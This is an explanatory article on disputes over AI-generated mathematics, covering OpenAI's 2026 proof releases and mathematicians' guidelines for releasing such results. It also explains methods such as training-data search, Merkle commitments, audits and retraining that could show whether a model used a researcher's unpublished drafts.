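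They don't ask companies to disclose training data, let anyone search it or open their models. This is a little surprising, given that Buckmaster's questions were only days old, but better disclosure wouldn't fix what they were objecting to. Even if OpenAI proved that no draft had influenced its model, the company would still have solved the problem faster than anyone could absorb the solution.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts, he points out that mathematicians already accept results that no one person has fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages written by many people. The comparison is reasonable for understanding but works less well for attribution, because the papers in the classification have named authors.

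### The advisory group's requests

The most detailed requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton supports. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided, with the company's agreement, to form an independent group instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, are unpaid. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) adds that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

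OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 21 September, reported that the Navier–Stokes model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The group's immediate task was to advise the company on how to release the results.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared eight days later, based partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. Before giving any advice on releases, the group addresses companies that try hard problems on models nobody else can use: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." The mathematician Matteo Capucci approved of putting this request first. In his summary of the group's advice, Capucci (2026) writes that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

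For companies that carry on anyway, AGMAI recommends that they:

- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result;
- document how they came to use AI on each problem and, for a large release, how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently;
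- deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls, with a record of later changes;
- formalise proofs as far as possible and help to pay for the work of understanding them.

The request that a company document how it came to use AI on a problem would have been particularly useful in September, because OpenAI would have had to state when it heard the rumour, what the rumour contained and when it first gave its agents the forced version of Navier–Stokes. A list of failures would also help readers judge how surprising each success is.

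These recommendations don't include disclosing training data, so a company could follow all of them and still leave Thom's question unanswered. The group may have thought a request for the data had no chance, or it may have concentrated on what most mathematicians had asked for.

Some mathematicians have more bargaining power because they run tests that companies want to take part in. The team behind First Proof, the set of unpublished research problems on which Google DeepMind did well in February, announced a second round with stricter terms. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that any company that wants to participate must provide access and transparency. The chance to participate gives a company a reason to comply that it doesn't have when it picks its own problems and publishes on its own website.

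### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after the guidelines appeared. In its announcement, OpenAI says it consulted the advisory group and drew on the recommendations. The table compares the release with the main requests.

| Request | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing hard problems on proprietary models | Declined, and defended the practice |
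| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model", the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Publish prompts and summarised reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give time and cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Report how many problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
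| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Released Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Give mathematicians access to the model | Said it was working to release the model |

OpenAI's disclosure of the number of attempts is an improvement on August, when it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. The number still comes only from the company, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, used it to calculate that the model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried, or 372 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is roughly 234 problems, or about 6% of those tried. For another 27% of the 372, the model proved special cases.

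Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results took the equivalent of about 11 attempts and cost $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

According to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, on most problems staff had little opportunity to steer the model and did not run 10,000 agents in the hope that one would succeed. The breadth of the release is also evidence that the model is generally good at mathematics, since it is unlikely that hundreds of people each typed the decisive step of a different solution into ChatGPT. But this argument applies to the results as a whole, and any one of them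 could still owe something to someone's draft.

The averages are least informative about the most important results. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says it did not obtain this result by its standard procedure, so the published description of how the model usually works doesn't apply to it. Leech and colleagues infer that the result took far more than three hours of computing. The theorem still meets a very high standard of correctness. Its proof is 199 pages long but easy to verify, because the theorem's statement in Lean takes only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

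Other manuscripts need more human work. On 10 October, 42% of the 372 problems had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Some papers also rely on other results from the same release. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions is 62 pages long and uses two of these new results, so a referee would have to check all three.

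OpenAI says it keeps testing unreleased models on mathematics because it wants to put its best tools in scientists' hands, and evaluating internal models helps it develop those tools faster. A company does have to test a model before releasing it, and unsolved problems are good tests because their solutions aren't in published papers. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI has to be the first to try famous problems. It could run many of its tests on fresh problems of the kind First Proof uses, or wait to try the famous ones until mathematicians have the same model.

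The free access for academics that OpenAI announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* doesn't solve this, because the programme could not include the model behind the October results while OpenAI kept that model internal.

### What changed by the end of October

The company did respond on funding. On 15 October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, including $5 million from OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports. The foundation's involvement fits the advisory group's view that AI companies shouldn't direct this work, although two of the three funders make models that the mathematicians will judge.

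A week later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated repositories, formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and long-term, mathematician-guided partnerships with AI companies. None of its seven top recommendations mentions training data.

On 26 October OpenAI released three more discoveries, including proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures. This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organised groups to study the results and advised on how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding.

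This description is more modest than the announcements of August, and it concedes much of what the medallists had argued. It also invites a comparison with other raw data in science. A biologist who deposits measurements in a public archive has to record where the samples came from and how the laboratory processed them. The equivalent record for a manuscript written by a model would include the checkpoint, the prompts and at least some account of the training data. The shepherds can improve how people check and explain a proof, but they have no more access to the training data than anyone else.

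### Other ways to release a result

Google DeepMind has sometimes worked more closely with outside mathematicians from the start. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), DeepMind's Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner and the outside mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano described how AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, performed on 67 problems. They discussed cases where it found nothing better than the known answer, and the paper has four named authors who can explain what they did. The underlying model was still closed. Google's practice also varies, since it announced AlphaProof long before it explained the method.

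Anthropic's Claude played a part in Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof, though Anthropic did not release the result. The proof's two named authors knew which papers they had started from and which tools they had used, so readers could ask them. But that doesn't make Claude's training data any more visible. If Claude had been trained on a stranger's chat and suggested an idea from it, neither mathematician would have known.

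### Don't human authors leave out most of what they have read?

A common reply to all these requests is that they hold AI to a standard no person meets. A mathematician who proves a theorem cites the results she used directly, but not everything those results depended on, let alone the lectures and textbooks that taught her how to think. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, makes this argument about long chains of proofs, and expects that credit for human work will inevitably be diluted as AI-generated proofs multiply.

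That is a good objection to demanding a complete list of sources, but Thom and Buckmaster each asked about a particular body of work. Colleagues would normally expect a human author to answer a question like that.

A mathematician who forgets where she got an idea wrongs one or two colleagues, but a model that can't keep track of its sources can make the same mistake in hundreds of papers on the same day, in fields where nobody at the company would notice. The advisory group's request for a literature search addresses this problem for published sources.

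A more important difference is how the company might have got the draft. Mathematicians mostly learn from work that others chose to publish or tell them about. OpenAI also stores drafts that people gave it in order to use a tool, and it has its own interest in solving the same problems. The closest human comparison is a referee, who receives an unpublished manuscript in confidence. Journals expect referees not to use it for their own research. If a referee announced a closely related theorem a few weeks later, saying that she reads a lot of things would not be an acceptable answer, even if she had discovered the theorem independently.

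The comparison isn't exact, because a referee knows that she has read the manuscript, while a training program may process a draft without any employee knowing. Users may also have agreed to terms that allow training, which no author does when submitting to a journal. Still, a default setting that allows training is weak evidence that a mathematician wanted to share an unfinished proof with a competitor.

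Finally, colleagues can't question a model the way they can question a human author. A person may lie or forget, but she can explain when she had the idea, show her notes and name the people she talked to, and her reputation suffers if her account proves false. A model has no reliable memory of where it learned something, and when a paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, readers can't tell which employee to ask.

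In principle, though, a company could answer some questions better than a person could, since nobody can search a mathematician's memory for a draft she read three years ago. OpenAI can search whatever training data it has kept and look up when it collected the data and which models it trained on them.

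## What evidence would show whether a model used someone's unpublished work?

To answer Thom or Buckmaster, a company could start by checking its account records, which would cost almost nothing. At the other extreme, it could retrain the model without their drafts, which could cost many millions of dollars. The cheaper steps can show whether the company trained on a text, but it would need the expensive ones to find out whether the text made any difference.

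### A report on one account

The report would list the account's plan, every change to its training setting, and any feedback that overrode the setting. It would also state when the company copied the account's conversations into training datasets and identify the checkpoints it trained on those datasets.

Dates alone can show that a model wasn't trained on a particular idea, without anyone searching the training data. Suppose that Maria Ortiz, our invented mathematician, works on a theorem with a chatbot from January to December. She switches off training at the end of June and has her key idea in October. In December the company announces a proof by a model whose newest user data is from August. If the setting worked, the company could have trained only on her drafts from January to June, which don't contain the key idea.

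But Ortiz would have to trust the company's dates. The report would also miss drafts that a co-author pasted into another account. And if the company had already detached her conversations from her account, the report might not show whether they entered a dataset.

### Searching the training data

The next step is to search the training data for the text itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It finds the passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's full training data. For the largest model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to post-training. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

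The search is fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance. Their index is in effect a list of every position in the data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all the places where "the error terms cancel" begins are next to each other. To find them, a program checks the middle entry, works out which half of the list the phrase belongs in, and repeats this with that half. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. If the phrase isn't there, the search ends between the two entries that would come just before and after it, and one of these contains the longest partial match.

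The system runs on one server with no AI chips and 40 terabytes of fast disks. Liu and colleagues note that any company can use it on its own models if it has their full training data. OpenAI has more than twice as much text to search, but searching it would cost very little compared with training.

Searching the training data for sentences from Ortiz's draft would show whether the company had trained on her wording. Searching it for sentences from the model's proof might also turn up a source nobody had suspected.

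The researchers warn users not to assume that a document matched in the second search caused the model's answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a math competition problem, and the system finds one of OLMo's calculations, 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, in the post-training data. The model may have learned the calculation there, but it is a standard one that the model could have learned from many other documents or worked out itself.

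Rewording is a bigger problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points below another method on a percentage scale for how near the top the true source ranked.

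Mathematicians often rename variables, so a search for exact wording can miss a copied passage. A company could replace every variable with a placeholder before searching, or use a model to look for passages with a similar meaning, but looser searches also find more unrelated passages. Even a practice problem that another model wrote from one of Ortiz's questions might not share a sentence with her chats. A long match would be excellent evidence that the company trained on her draft, but finding no match would show only that her exact wording wasn't in the datasets searched.

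### An independent auditor

An auditor could check that the company searched the right datasets for every checkpoint. The auditor could also do things that no search engine can, such as reading the practice problems from the relevant months, looking for Ortiz's idea expressed in different words, examining the agents' logs and questioning staff.

No AI company seems to have published an independent audit of a frontier model's training data in 2025 or 2026. The New York Times' lawyers came closest when they searched some of OpenAI's data during their lawsuit. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains why such audits are rare. The auditor has to see trade secrets, understand how companies train models, and have strong enough security to avoid leaks, and often there is nobody both sides trust. These obstacles seem smaller in a dispute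 about one draft, because the two sides could agree on an engineer to run the search and a mathematician to compare the ideas.

They could also limit what the auditor learns. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI training, describes checking a company's training records on a neutral computer cluster. The company first verifies that the cluster can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage. Ortiz could have her draft compared with the data in the same way, without showing the draft to a competitor.

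However, an auditor may not notice if the company leaves out a dataset. Training logs record how many tokens the company used at each stage, so the auditor could check whether the datasets add up to that total. This would expose a large omission, but a 20,000-token draft could be smaller than the rounding error.

### Committing to a dataset in advance

A company could make it harder to change its account of the data later by publishing a fingerprint of the dataset before it announces a result. A hash function can produce this fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a number of fixed length, typically about 77 digits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different number, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same number.

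Suppose the dataset consists of four documents with the hashes 81, 12, 58 and 35. The company sorts them into 12, 35, 58, 81 and then hashes them in pairs:

- 12 and 35 together give 64.
- 58 and 81 together give 27.
- 64 and 27 together give 90.

This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and 90 is its root. The company publishes the root. If it later adds, removes or edits a document, the recomputed root will no longer match the published one.

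Ortiz's draft has the hash 47, which would belong between 35 and 58. To show that 35 is in the second position, the company gives her the numbers 12 and 27. She hashes 12 with 35 to get 64, then 64 with 27 to get 90, which matches the published root. The company shows in the same way that 58 is in the third position. Since nothing can sit between the second and third positions, her draft isn't in the tree, and she has learned this without seeing any of the documents. For a dataset the size of OLMo's, the tree would have 32 levels, so the company would send her at most 64 hashes, about two kilobytes.

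This works only if the list is sorted. Otherwise, a dishonest company could hide 47 by placing it after 81. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, the company publishes the whole sorted list so that anyone can check the order.

The proof also covers only one exact version of the document. If the company masked Ortiz's name before training, its copy has a different hash, so the absence of 47 is only weak evidence that the company didn't use the document. Hashing many short, overlapping passages would help detect edited copies like this, but not reworded passages.

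A more serious weakness is that the company may have trained on a fifth document and left it out of the tree. If that document was Ortiz's draft, the proof she checked would still work. The tree proves that her draft is absent from the set the company committed to, but not that the company trained on nothing else.

The commitment is still worth having because it stops a company from quietly removing a draft from its records after the author complains. It also takes little computing time, since a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would get through 40 terabytes of text in about 11 hours.

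A company could even send users the hashes of the conversations it copies into its training data. Ortiz could then ask whether a hash she received was in the tree, and the company wouldn't have to store her name with the text.

### Proving that nothing else went in

Research on proofs of training data tries to show which data a finished model was trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the company give a verifier its data, its code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and checks that the result nearly matches the second. If the company secretly used extra data, the result should differ.

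Retraining takes a lot of computing power, so Choi and colleagues added tests that need less. A model usually predicts a text best just after training on it, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint fits the data the company says it used. The company also has to derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that would lead to the same model. In their main setup, the tests would use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training.

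These tests would probably miss Ortiz's draft. In their experiments on added data, Choi and colleagues increased one segment of the training data by 5% or 50%, and they acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions such as individual copyrighted works. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts mathematics problems, because the data for that stage isn't known in advance.

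*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records evidence throughout training. At each update of the model's parameters, it stores hashes of the data and of a compressed summary of the parameters. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with up to two billion parameters, and in their main tests it made training at most 19% slower. It almost always detected hidden data in the amounts known to work in poisoning attacks.

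A single draft is harder to detect than many. If the company hides undeclared data in *k* training updates and the software checks a random 1% of all updates, the chance of catching at least one of the *k* is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is 1% for a draft that affects one update, 63% for 100 updates and 95% for 300. A year of near-identical drafts might therefore be detectable, but a single chat probably wouldn't be unless the software checked far more updates, which would slow training.

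Liu and Sharma's method also does not certify anything about models available only through a service, such as GPT-6 Astra. An auditor with access to the weights and training records might still be able to use the method.

A company could also hide data by training on it before the recorded training begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on private data and then on the declared data. The records would have to go back to the model's random starting parameters to rule this out. If OpenAI built its Navier–Stokes model on an older one, as seems likely, the older model would need the same records. Any model that generated synthetic training data for the Navier–Stokes model would need them too.

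A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used such proofs to show that a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset, but only for image classifiers and small recommender systems. Proving every training step for a large language model is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network.

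In the method of Liang and colleagues, the company instead proves how well its finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. The company must commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations they tested. The overview *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of proof, which certifies one property, from proofs that every training update used the committed data.

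Ortiz could use Liang and colleagues' method to learn an unreleased model's loss on her drafts, which she couldn't get from any chatbot. She would still have to work out how low the loss would have been if the model had never seen the drafts.

The most ambitious proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, is for frontier models. The company would publish the root of its dataset's hash tree before training starts. Devices controlled by an auditor would then record hashes of the traffic between the company's machines, making it harder to invent records of training that never happened. During the run, the auditor could ask the company to prove that randomly chosen steps followed the training plan.

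They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Their design doesn't yet cover post-training by reinforcement learning. It also couldn't help with the disputes of 2026, because a company would have to set it up before training.

### Training again without the drafts

To find out whether a draft helped the model find a proof, the company could train two models in the same way, except that it leaves the draft and anything derived from it out of one model's training. It could then compare how often each model finds the proof. If the draft was used only in post-training, the company could go back to the last checkpoint before that and repeat only the later stages.

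Each model would need to attempt the proof several times. If the model with the drafts found it in eight of ten attempts and the other in two, this would be fairly strong evidence that the drafts helped. For Navier–Stokes, where one search cost several million dollars, twenty attempts would cost tens of millions, not counting the training.

A version that needs less compute would test only the decisive step. The company could give both models the problem and the first half of the proof, and count how often each suggests the key idea over thousands of short attempts. This would show whether the drafts made the model more likely to suggest the idea, but not whether the whole search would have failed without them.

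Researchers may eventually be able to estimate the result without retraining. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a method for predicting what a model would output if its developer had left out part of the training data. The computation needed to prepare the method, relative to ordinary training, grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. For an error of 0.1, that factor is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gunn has tested the method's main assumption only in a minimal set of experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model.

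Another approach is to train a model only on material from before a fixed date. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded could not have read the answer. The equivalent test for Buckmaster and Alpöge would use a model trained on no data from after they began their project. If that model solved forced Navier–Stokes without access to the web, it could not have used their drafts.

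This test is more informative when the model succeeds. A model may fail because it lacks the drafts, because it lacks a year of published mathematics, or because it is too weak for the problem. Newer knowledge can also leak in. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, synthetic data may come from a newer model, and the people who write the prompts know which approach worked. Even if a fixed-date model succeeds, the disputed model may still have used the drafts.

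### A year of drafts in a company's tool

If a company's model proved the theorem Ortiz had been working on all year, she would need different evidence to answer each of her questions.

| Ortiz's question | Best evidence | What could still mislead her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the settings allow training on my chats? | The account report | Feedback, or a co-author's account |
| Did the company train on my text? | An audited search of every dataset for every checkpoint | A missing dataset, or rewording |
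| Did it train on something derived from my text? | Records of where practice problems and synthetic data came from | The company may not have kept them |
| Did the agents read my drafts while they worked? | The agents' access logs | Incomplete logs |
| Did my drafts help the model find the proof? | Retraining without them | Too few attempts, or derived data left in |
| Could a model have found the proof without them? | A fixed-date model | The model may be too weak |

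She should start with the account report and the model's data cutoffs, because these may rule out most of her drafts at once. If any remain, she can then search for her most distinctive sentences and formulas. Retraining makes sense only if the search or the company's records show that the model was trained on her work, and probably only if a lot depends on the result.

Suppose the auditor finds her drafts in the training data, but a model trained without them succeeds just as often. She would have a serious complaint if her settings forbade the company from training on them, but there would be little reason to think the discovery depended on them.

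### What researchers can do now

Researchers can keep their own dated evidence. If Ortiz publishes only a hash of each draft, the draft stays private, but she can later reveal the file and show that it existed when she published the hash. She has to keep the exact file, since even a changed comma would break the match. Depositing the full draft publicly makes a claim to priority easier to understand, but it exposes the idea to competitors and web crawlers. Neither kind of deposit shows that a company trained on the draft. She should also save her chats and take dated screenshots of her privacy settings.

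A business account with OpenAI or Anthropic is the simplest way to keep drafts out of training, as long as every co-author uses one and nobody sends feedback. Ortiz would still rely on the company to follow its own rules, though a contract would give her a stronger claim if it didn't.

A researcher can protect her drafts much better by running an open-weight model on her own computer with web search turned off, because the drafts never reach an AI company. But the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware and still trail the best closed ones. Running a model locally also doesn't protect other people, whose unpublished drafts its maker may have used for training.

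If she does use a company's tool, she can put a different canary, a long random string, in each draft and record the strings in her dated deposits. Even if a chatbot never reproduces one, the canaries would help if the company ever agreed to search its training data. They would be the easiest thing to look for, unless the company's filters had removed them, because they almost certainly wouldn't appear in the data by coincidence.
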